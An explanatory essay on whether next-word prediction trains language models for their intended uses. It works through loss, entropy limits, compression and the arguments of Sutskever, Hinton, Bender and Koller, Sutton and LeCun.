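# Whether next-word prediction trains language models for what they are meant to do

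## What a language model is trained to do and what it is wanted for

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that could come next. Its developers first train it only to predict how existing texts continue, using an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. People use the finished model to answer questions, write software and summarise reports, and they want its output to be coherent, logical, true and useful, but the definition of that first training task includes none of these qualities.

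Critics therefore often argue that training a model to predict text is different from training it for use, so a model may predict text very well and still write text that fails the people who rely on it. Some make the stronger criticism that a network trained only to predict words has not necessarily learned what they mean. Judging either criticism requires knowing what the training measures, which is more specific than the phrase "predicting the next word" suggests.

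### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The list for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 entries. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) counted an average of 4.79 characters of web text per token for this model.

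Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every entry on that list, given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their simplified model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the training text continues with "all", the error at that position is the negative natural logarithm of 0.44, which is 0.82 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If it continues with "that", the error is 2.53 nats. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, the error would be zero. How the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens does not affect the error at that position.

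The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the actual token would have received more probability, and it repeats this across a body of text that may run to trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own right answers. The average error over a text of T tokens is the loss, or cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

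Developers train on this quantity and then report it for text that the model has not seen. Lower is better.

The chain rule of probability connects single tokens to whole texts. It states that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The loss is therefore the negative log-probability of the entire text divided by its length. Any probability distribution over whole texts, including one that favours sound proofs over unsound ones, factors into next-token probabilities in this way, so predicting "only the next word", as the criticism puts it, is not a mathematical restriction. The limits of real models come from finite networks, finite data and the particular texts in the data.

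Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over OLMo's list of tokens would have a perplexity of 100,278 and a loss of about 11.5 nats.

The sentence "With the reign of Augustus the Roman Empire began" illustrates the calculation. The probabilities below are invented, each word counts as one token, and the full stop is not counted.

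| Token | Probability given the words before it | Error in nats |
|---|---|---|
| With | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| the | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| reign | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| of | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Augustus | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| the | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Roman | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Empire | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| began | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The errors add up to about 20.7 nats. Dividing by nine tokens gives a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 9.9. A third of the total comes from "reign", because few sentences that open with "With the" continue that way. The word "began", on which the historical claim depends, contributes 0.69 nats.

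Jurafsky and Martin warn that per-token figures are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, because the tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Many researchers therefore convert the loss to nats or bits per character or byte.

### The floor that the text itself sets

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because writers continue the same text in different ways. Suppose that after "With the reign of Augustus the Roman Empire", 90 writers in 100 put "began" and the other 10 put "expanded". A model that matches these frequencies exactly assigns the words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its average loss is 0.33 nats. Splitting the probability evenly raises the average loss to 0.69. Raising the probability of "began" to 0.99 also increases it, to 0.47, because the loss is much larger when the next word is "expanded".

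Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the general relation as a sum, in which p stands for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's:

$$L(q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Both terms are averages over contexts. H(p), the entropy of the text, is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Better training can reduce only this second term. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives the same identity for an ideal predictor, whose average error equals the conditional entropy of the next token.

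So the target of pre-training is how often people write a given word in a given context. Whether the word is true or useful affects the target only by influencing what people write.

Nobody observes the floor directly. In the mid-20th century Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of printed English and estimated the floor at roughly one bit per character. Scheibner and colleagues remark that large language models are now trained on essentially this guessing game. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, replaced the human guessers with a language model and measured 2.56 nats per token on 925 short stories from Reddit, a perplexity of about 13. This agrees with Shannon's estimate at three to four characters per token. Their estimates were lower for children's stories and higher for modern poetry.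 All such measurements are upper bounds on the floor, since they include the model's errors.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334, for web text collected in August 2026. At OLMo's 4.79 characters per token, that would be about 1.5 nats per token. This conversion is rough because the tokenizer figure comes from a different sample of web pages.

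The floor also drops as the preceding text gets longer. Scheibner and colleagues gave four models longer and longer passages of web text, and in most of them the error was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. The error on poems did seem to level off. A reader who has seen twenty pages knows more about the next word than one who has seen a paragraph, so some of what looks like inherent randomness comes from missing context.

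The floor on the loss does not limit how good the writing can be. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses computer code as an example. Many programs meet the same specification and differ only in variable names, layout or method, so the next token stays uncertain although it is clear whether a program works. The loss measures uncertainty about the wording, which is separate from uncertainty about the answer.

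### From predicting text to writing it

During training, the model always predicts from the true preceding text. If it gives "the" the highest probability after "So long and thanks for" and the text has "all", the training program records the error and continues with "all". This is called teacher forcing. When the model writes, there is no true text to continue from. It produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens, a separate procedure picks one, and that token joins the input for the next step. This is called autoregressive generation. A poor choice early in an answer therefore becomes part of the context for everything after it. Some researchers blame this mismatch with training for failures of planning.

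The text a language model produces depends on how tokens are picked as well as on the probabilities it predicts. Always taking the most probable token gives generic and often repetitive text, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities can produce strange sentences, because unlikely tokens are individually rare but collectively common. The usual remedy is a setting called temperature, a number that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Adjusting the temperature changes what the network writes without changing the network itself or its loss on existing text.

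Some models, such as Google's BERT (2018), the best known, learn by masked-word prediction instead. The training program hides some of the words in a passage, and the network predicts them from the text on both sides. People use such models mainly to classify and analyse text, since the models have no natural way of continuing it.

A chatbot also goes through more than one kind of training. Pre-training, the large first stage described so far, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. All later training that shapes behaviour is post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good responses, and preference alignment, in which people usually mark one of two continuations as better and the model trains to produce the better kind. Instruction tuning still uses the cross-entropy loss, but the text consists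 of examples of the wanted behaviour. Preference alignment changes the objective, because the training signal depends on which continuation people preferred.

A base model has learned only to predict the next word. For the chatbots in public use, that describes only the starting point, since every one of them began as a base model, according to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*.

### The popular form of the claim

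The criticism reached a wide public through explainers written after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* explains, without criticising it, that ChatGPT writes an essay by repeatedly working out what the next word should be. AssemblyAI's *How ChatGPT actually works* distinguishes a model's capability (how well it optimises its training objective) from its alignment (whether that objective matches what people want), and concludes that the way models like GPT-3 learn makes them misaligned. The remedy it proposes is further training with human feedback, which OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's sibling model.

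The article's main example is a sentence about the Roman Empire with the verb missing before "with the reign of Augustus". AssemblyAI argued that a model might fill the gap with "began" or "ended", since both are likely there, even though they give the sentence opposite meanings. It concluded that the training objective does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones.

The example has two flaws. AssemblyAI calls both versions historically correct, but Augustus is usually considered the first emperor, so the sentence with "ended" is false. AssemblyAI may have confused him with Romulus Augustulus, the last emperor in the West. The blank also belongs to masked-word prediction, in which the model sees the words on both sides. ChatGPT and similar models read from left to right, so they would have to choose the verb before reaching the name. The sentence worked out above avoids this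 second problem by putting Augustus first.

The loss formula contains no term for importance. Giving "began" a probability of 0.5 when it could have been 0.9 adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats, to the loss on that token. This raises the average loss over the nine words from 2.23 to 2.30, and the perplexity from 9.3 to 9.9. The increase is the same whether the missing 0.4 went to "ended", which reverses the meaning, or to "started", which preserves it. Raising the probability of "reign" from 0.001 to 0.0018 would reduce the loss by the same amount, though no reader would notice the improvement.

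AssemblyAI went further and suggested that a model trained in this way may not learn higher-level representations of what a text means. The arithmetic does not support that. A penalty of 0.59 nats is small compared with the loss for the whole sentence, but training acts to reduce it every time a text says when the Empire began. The formula gives the penalty for an error, but finding out which errors remain after training on a large part of the web requires examining trained models.

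McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) have since argued more carefully, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, that fully understanding these systems requires taking into account the task they were trained on, which is predicting the next word of text from the Internet. On this view, the training task helps predict where a model will be strong or weak, but leaves open how much the model has learned.

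### Loss, representations, text and purpose

Much of the disagreement comes from sliding between four different things, and Augustus can serve once more to keep them apart.

The loss measures how much probability the model gave to the words that historians, students and forum users actually wrote.

A representation is a pattern of numbers inside the network that encodes something about the text or what it describes. In this case, it might encode that Augustus came at the start of a line of emperors. The loss formula uses only the output probabilities, so it does not determine whether a network gives "began" a high probability by using such a representation or by using memorized sentences that are similar.

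The generated text is what the model writes when a student asks how the Empire began. It depends on the network, the temperature, the wording of the question and the tokens already written. A model could encode the right fact and still produce a wrong sentence because an unlucky draw picked the wrong token.

People decide what a language model is for. The student wants a correct answer, while a novelist might want an alternative history in which Augustus is the last emperor, so the same sentence would suit only one of them. Developers sometimes write down what they want, as Anthropic does in what it calls a constitution, a long description of the character its model Claude should have. Understanding AI contrasts this description with the many factors that can make a model play some other character. Some purposes also determine the right answer more fully than others. According to Majumdar,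 arithmetic and formal proofs have an output that the question fully determines, factual questions have one that more information could determine, and creative writing has no such output, because its success depends partly on the reader.

To conclude that a language model cannot be relied on because it only predicts the next word, one has to show how the loss shapes the model's representations, how those representations shape its text, and how well that text serves the model's purpose. The opposite conclusion, that a low enough loss will bring everything else with it, requires the same steps. Each step is an empirical question, and a good result on one does not settle the next. Jurafsky and Martin say plainly that the training algorithms they describe have no way to enforce truth.

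## The view that good enough prediction requires understanding

Some of the people behind modern language models believe that a low enough loss brings understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known argument for this in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. A transcript is online as *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023).

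Sutskever told Huang that GPT-4 beat its predecessor mainly because its base model predicted the next word more accurately. To explain how prediction relates to understanding, he asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the culprit, and the network has to predict the name from many possible ones. As a network gets better at predicting such words, Sutskever said, its understanding of the text keeps increasing.

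Huang added that naming the murderer takes a fair amount of reasoning. Sutskever replied that the networks' reasoning was not yet at the level of their other abilities, though he thought it fairly likely that further work of the same kind would improve it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and once taught Sutskever, made a stronger claim in Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023). He said that understanding what people are saying is "the only way" to be really good at predicting the next word, so training a model to predict means "actually forcing it to understand". In CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), he supported this with GPT-4's answer to a riddle. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4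 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones alone. The answer is good, but it is weak evidence about prediction because GPT-4 had also been through post-training.

The argument has four steps:

1. People write about a world they share, so their words depend on facts, on their own purposes and on rules such as those of arithmetic.
2. Nobody can predict some of those words well without working out the facts, purposes or rules behind them.
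3. Every badly predicted word adds to the loss, and training keeps pushing the loss down.
4. Training that goes far enough must therefore produce a network that does this working out.

Few people dispute that text contains information about the world. Sutskever called text a projection of the world, and gave the example that networks that have only processed text still place red closer to orange than to blue. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he extended this to people. He believed a good enough predictor could deduce people's thoughts and feelings from what they write.

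The claim that understanding is the only way to predict well is harder to defend. A reader commenting on Gelman (2023), *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, pointed out that Hinton simply assumes it. One could as easily assume that ChatGPT does not understand, note that it predicts very well, and conclude that there must be another way to do so.

Whether good prediction requires understanding depends on the word being predicted. A network that reliably predicts the sum of two eight-digit numbers must be doing something equivalent to addition, because there are about eight quadrillion such pairs, too many to memorise. But a network can get better at predicting the murderer's name in a detective novel without using the clues, because reviews and plot summaries on the web give away the endings of famous novels, and by convention the murderer is often a character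 the reader has stopped suspecting.

People also disagree about what counts as understanding. *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports a 2024 talk in which Hinton contrasted modern models with old autocomplete, which predicted "chips" after "fish and" because it had often seen the phrase. A modern network turns words into features, lets the features interact and uses the result to predict the features of the next word. Hinton said that this is understanding. By that definition, the small model he built in 1985, with about 1,000 adjustable weights and 100 training examples, also understood.

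Gelman, a statistician, wants more than that. He says he often does "autocomplete" himself in research meetings, when a problem reminds him of something and he passes it on. He considers this useful but different from stopping to reason a problem through. His colleague Bob Carpenter replied that the distinction is less sharp, because people practise chains of reasoning until they can run through them by association.

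### Prediction as compression

Sutskever came to this view through data compression. He told Huang that one of OpenAI's first big ideas was that a network that compresses data really well must extract the hidden regularities in it. The connection between compression and prediction is exact, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains.

If a sender and a receiver have the same language model, the sender can store a whole text as one number between 0 and 1, using a method called arithmetic coding. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, keeps the part belonging to the actual token, and divides that part in the same way for each following token. Any number inside the final interval identifies the text, because the receiver can make the same divisions and see where the number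 falls. Delétang and colleagues give an example that uses the letters of "AIXI" as tokens. "A" has a probability of 0.45 and narrows the interval to 0–0.45, the first "I" narrows it to 0.09–0.36, and after all four letters, seven binary digits are enough to identify the final interval.

A likely token leaves a wide interval, which takes few digits to specify. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so the total for a whole text is the training loss, measured in bits and added up instead of averaged. The sentence about Augustus, with its invented probabilities, takes 29.8 bits, compared with 392 in ordinary storage at eight bits per character. A model with a lower loss on a text can always store it in fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also explains, but whether such a model scores better on tests has to be measured.

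There is a mathematical version of the claim that perfect prediction captures whatever produced the text. Delétang and colleagues recall an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It mixes the predictions of every possible computer program and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. For any text x and any program q, the ideal predictor S satisfies

$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

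So if some program q predicts human writing by modelling people and their world, the ideal predictor, Solomonoff's mixture, needs at most ℓ(q) more bits than q to encode the text, however long the text is. Any excess per token therefore approaches zero as the text gets longer. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's mixture, and the inequality does not cover a network with limited size and training.

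Real models compress surprisingly well. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, on patches of photographs and on recorded speech. It reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. These figures leave out the size of the model. If the weights are included, one gigabyte of Wikipedia compressed with Llama 2 7B takes up about fourteen gigabytes.

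In the same experiments, better text prediction did not always improve compression of other kinds of data. Small networks trained only on Wikipedia made the images and speech larger. The largest of these networks compressed Wikipedia more than the smallest did (to 17.0% of its original size, compared with 30.9%), but it also expanded the images more (to 216%, compared with 194%).

Any compressor can serve as a predictor, so the compression program gzip is in a sense a language model. It shrinks Wikipedia to about a third of its size by finding repeated strings, but nobody thinks it understands the articles. Compression supports Sutskever's conclusion only where shallow regularities have been exhausted and further compression depends on something deeper.

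### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI's first striking evidence that this happens came in 2017, when Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they wrote that it was not obvious whether such a low-level task would lead to high-level representations.

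They then used the network's internal state to classify reviews as positive or negative, and found that one of its 4,096 units was almost as accurate alone as all of them together. A simple threshold on that unit correctly classified 92.3% of a standard set of film reviews, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units. The unit also affected what the network wrote. When the researchers fixed it at its positive value, the network produced favourable reviews, and at its negative value it produced mostly complaints, with some favourable sentences.

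The network learned to track sentiment without being explicitly trained to, because, as The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* explains, the mood of a review helps to predict its characters. In an idealised review, the writer is either pleased or annoyed throughout and uses twenty words of opinion. A model that ignores mood has to split its probability evenly between praise and complaint at each of those words, for a total loss of 20 bits, while a model that tracks mood loses one bit on the first and almost nothing on the other nineteen.

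The researchers chose reviews as training text because they wanted to study sentiment, which made the conditions favourable. The network was poor at judging how closely related two sentences describing pictures or videos were. On a large set of reviews of local businesses, it reached 95.2% accuracy, slightly below the 95.6% of a method that only counts short phrases. Still, the experiment showed that predicting characters can produce a representation of something that no single character expresses.

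### Shaping a network and describing it

Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, has a different argument against the phrase "just a next-token predictor". He thinks it confuses the process that shaped a system with how the system works. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is thinking about maths, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Many neuroscientists also think that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still learns a way of adding.

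In the CBS interview, Hinton similarly says that designing the learning algorithm was a bit like designing the principle of evolution. People designed the algorithm, he says, and it then produced networks that nobody designed. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, notes that language models start training with nothing like a dictionary and that nobody ever gives them one.

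Alexander's best example comes from research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is itself a next-token prediction task. As Alexander understands the result, the network represents its position in the line as a point on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and rotates such curves to compare that position with the expected length of the line. The network therefore makes this prediction by counting and comparing rather than by looking up which token tends to follow which.

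Alexander is right that we can't conclude from the objective that a network is shallow inside, but we can't conclude that it is deep either. He writes only that the inside of a model "probably" resembles a world model.

### Predicting a writer and imitating one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the task of predicting human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, contrary to a common assumption. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The author only had to pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first, so to predict "89" it has to factor that number, which is much harder.

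Predicting ordinary writing can also be harder than producing it. A scientist writes down the results of an experiment after doing it, whereas the model has to predict them from the description of the method. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

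Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human, and several readers objected that the two have no common scale. In the replies he accepted a narrower reading, that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability. This narrower claim is sound, but it concerns what training rewards, not what models end up able to do. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models will not factor large numbers.

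The primes also show that a model cannot always reach the floor on its loss in practice. If the list always puts the smaller factor first, the product fully determines the next number, so that number adds nothing to the entropy of the text. But when the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method on an ordinary computer can find them from their product in a reasonable time. Some of the loss above the floor will therefore remain even with more training.

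### What training rewards first

Every version of the argument is strongest in the limit of perfect prediction, where any failure to work something out would raise the loss. Real models fall short of that limit, and even a small gap is compatible with many failures. Suppose a novel has six suspects and its clues settle who did it. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the six names loses ln 6, or 1.79 nats, on the culprit's name. A model whose average loss is only 0.01 nats per token above the lowest possible could still be guessing this way at every such word, provided that such words make up no more than about one token in 180.

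Training can also lower the loss in easier ways. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, solving the murder reduces the total loss once, by 1.79 nats. Raising the probability of each of 5,000 commas from 0.500 to 0.505 reduces it by about 50 nats, nearly 28 times as much. A network of limited size will tend to learn what reduces the loss most on average for the capacity it takes up, which favours regularities that matter on almost every page.

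In Sutskever's favor, following a plot helps predict words throughout a novel, not just on the last page. Carpenter points out that a system that could not keep track of who did what to whom could not use pronouns sensibly, and a novel contains thousands of them. So there is good reason to expect a network to learn early from prediction who the characters are and what has happened to them, just as the review network learned about mood. There is much less reason to expect it to learn early how to infer the murderer from a muddy boot in chapter three, because few words in any library depend on that skill alone.

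As a model learns the common regularities, more of the loss that training can still remove comes from the difficult words, and the pressure to learn deduction grows in proportion. Sutskever and Hinton are right that this pressure exists, but their argument doesn't establish how low the loss must fall before the pressure dominates.

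## The view that predicting words is the wrong goal

Some researchers think predicting words is the wrong thing to train a machine for, however low the loss falls. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a learner cannot work out what words mean from text alone. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, argues that a predictor has no goal. Yann LeCun, once Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that machines should predict what happens in the world, and that tokens are the wrong units for doing so. These objections are independent, so someone could agree with Sutton about goals and still believe that a model can learn meaning from text.

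### Learning meaning from text alone

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. Their paper grew out of a long Twitter dispute in 2018, which *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts.

The claim depends on how they define the two words. Form is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

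$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

E stands for expressions and I for communicative intents, which are what speakers use expressions to achieve. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. An expression also has a conventional meaning that stays the same across uses, but Bender and Koller hold that this too must connect to something outside language, for instance through a way of testing whether a sentence is true.

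Their best-known argument is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see either island, but he is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict accurately how B will answer A. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

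O manages small talk, because its purpose is mainly companionship and any reply that fits the conversation will do. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. He replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that after similar messages, and A may well accept it, since she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no useful answer. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried a similar request.

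They say more text would not help. However long O listens, people will keep forming new intents, so he would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

Bender and Koller use two narrower cases to isolate what they think is missing. In one, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, but argue that the unfairness comes from what the training data leaves out.

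Defenders of prediction reply that text contains information about the world, and that O has encountered very little text. He knows only the chat of two castaways, whereas a language model is also trained on carpentry manuals, physics textbooks and advice on bears. Both sides agree that no system could memorise every possible exchange, and Bender and Koller conclude that O must eventually fail. But this is also a reason to expect that a good enough predictor has found a general method, as with the sums of eight-digit numbers. A network that has learned how ropes, weights and levers relate to one another could give advice about a catapult that nobody has described before.

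The reply is strongest for computer code, because the inputs and outputs of many programs are text. Bender and Koller concede that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check, for example, that a function called with 2 and 3 returns 5. They accept that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. A next-token predictor seems not to need this, because its training already rewards it for predicting the "5" in such a test, and working out what the function returns is one way to do that.

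The reply doesn't address the problem of reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. From text, O could learn that coconuts are brown, hairy and hard, and that brown is darker than orange, but all of this relates words to other words. Bender and Koller say that he could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The relations among words may be distinctive enough to match with the relations among sights, but that would have to be shown.

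Connecting words to things matters more for some purposes than for others. A student who asks how the Roman Empire began does not need the model to recognise Augustus, but someone who sends a robot to fetch a coconut needs it to recognise the fruit. Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings. They say a model might learn some meaning from texts paired with pictures or with information about what the texts mean. Current chatbots can give sensible advice to A, the islander facing a bear in their thought experiment, but this does not refute their claim because these chatbots have also been through post-training.

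### Whether prediction is a goal

Sutton, who received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, made his case in a September 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He likes the definition by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction is a language model's goal, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal", because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive.

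Teacher forcing illustrates his point. During pre-training, the text continues in the same way whatever the model predicts, so its predictions have no consequences and it cannot learn from them what its actions would cause.

Sutton distinguished predicting what a person would say from predicting what will happen. Patel objected that a model, if asked, will predict how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it would not change if the user then did something else.

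This is only partly right. A base model reading a dialogue assigns probabilities to both speakers' words, so an unexpected reply produces a large error. The model can also use the reply in writing its next sentence, and Patel pointed out that models working on a maths problem sometimes detect a mistake and start again. But after training ends, the error normally doesn't change the weights, so the model loses any information it gained from the reply once the conversation is no longer in its input.

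Sutton's other complaint is that a language model has no measure of better or worse. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings the most reward. Pre-training measures how good the model's predictions are, but not how good the outcomes are. Suppose a model learns from forum posts about fixing a leaking tap. Its loss is lowest when the probability it gives each piece of advice matches how often people gave that advice, even if following the most common advice would flood the kitchen. If some users came back to complain about the flood, the model also learns to predict their complaints, but the loss doesn't penalize it for giving advice that leads to them.

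In the kind of agent Sutton wants, a policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception component represents the current situation, and a transition model predicts what will happen if the agent does something. In chess, capturing a piece raises the value function's estimate of the chance of winning, and that rise reinforces the move immediately rather than when the game ends. The agent improves its transition model by comparing predictions with what it then observes.

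One reply is that later training by reward can supply both things Sutton finds missing. A model rewarded for correct answers has a measure of better and worse, and its own output affects what it learns. Patel gave the example of models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such models are in some way given the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

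Sutton also doubts that text is a good place to start. In his reading of AI history, researchers who built human knowledge into their systems got locked into that approach and eventually lost to methods that relied on computation and experience. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no Arctic hunter could work out alone how to hunt seals and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton agreed about the hunters but called imitation a small addition to trial and error.

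In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel said that he now understood Sutton's position better but still disagreed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described imitation learning as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode is "a token long", and said that it can obviously help models learn from ground truth later. The comparison helps show how one kind of training can lead into the other, but an episode that ends after one token is too short to include the consequences that Sutton thinks a model needs to learn about.

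Intelligence in McCarthy's sense may not require a system to have its own goals, either. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that the definition should be read broadly enough to include pursuing someone else's goals, since an "intelligent servant is quite conceivable". For a chatbot, the relevant goals are mostly its users'.

Sutton's most durable point is that the world is too large for developers to teach a system everything before release, including what a particular client likes or how a particular company works. A model with fixed weights can use such facts only while they are in its input. But this limitation comes from freezing a model after training, and it would apply equally to one trained entirely by reward.

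### Predicting the world's next state

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models. A world model is an internal representation of a situation and its rules that stays consistent across questions and supports correct predictions about new cases. LeCun wants to train for one directly. As 김, in *얀 르쿤 교수 "LLM, 5년 내에 구식될 것…AGI 표현 안 좋아해" 왜?*, reported from a lecture in Seoul in 2025, his system would predict the state of the world at time t+1 from its state at time t, simulate several sequences of actions and choose one that meets its goal. In symbols, with s for an abstract representation of the state and a for an action, the prediction is

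$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A language model instead predicts a probability for every possible next token. LeCun thinks this works for language because language consists of a limited number of discrete symbols, according to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a report of an interview from 2026. The physical world is continuous and has far too many dimensions for a model to list every possible outcome. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

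A network can avoid the long list by predicting an image piece by piece, since the chain rule applies to pixels as well as words. LeCun's deeper objection is that most of the detail is unpredictable and unimportant. If someone pushes an open bottle full of water, an onlooker knows that it may fall over, but not in which direction or how the light on it will change. Much of the effort of predicting every pixel goes into such details. LeCun's proposed architecture, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), converts both the present and the future into abstract representations and predicts one from the other, so it can leave out the unpredictable details.

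LeCun has a second complaint, about planning. In his keynote at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, in September 2026, he called the production of a single token a passive reaction with no reasoning in it, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited transcript in Chinese. Models now write out intermediate steps before answering, but in the interview that 鉅亨網 reported, he said that this only compares which text sounds more like a good plan. It does not simulate how the world would change if someone carried the plan out. (He also argues that errors compound as a model writes.)

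His example is a question about whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many language models recommend walking because it is close, even though the car has to be there too. This mistake is weak evidence that text lacks the necessary information. Many texts mention people driving to a car wash, so the models may have failed to use information that was in their training data.

LeCun also compares the amount of text a large model trains on with the amount of visual data a young child receives, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reports. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes per second through the optic nerves, which comes to 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

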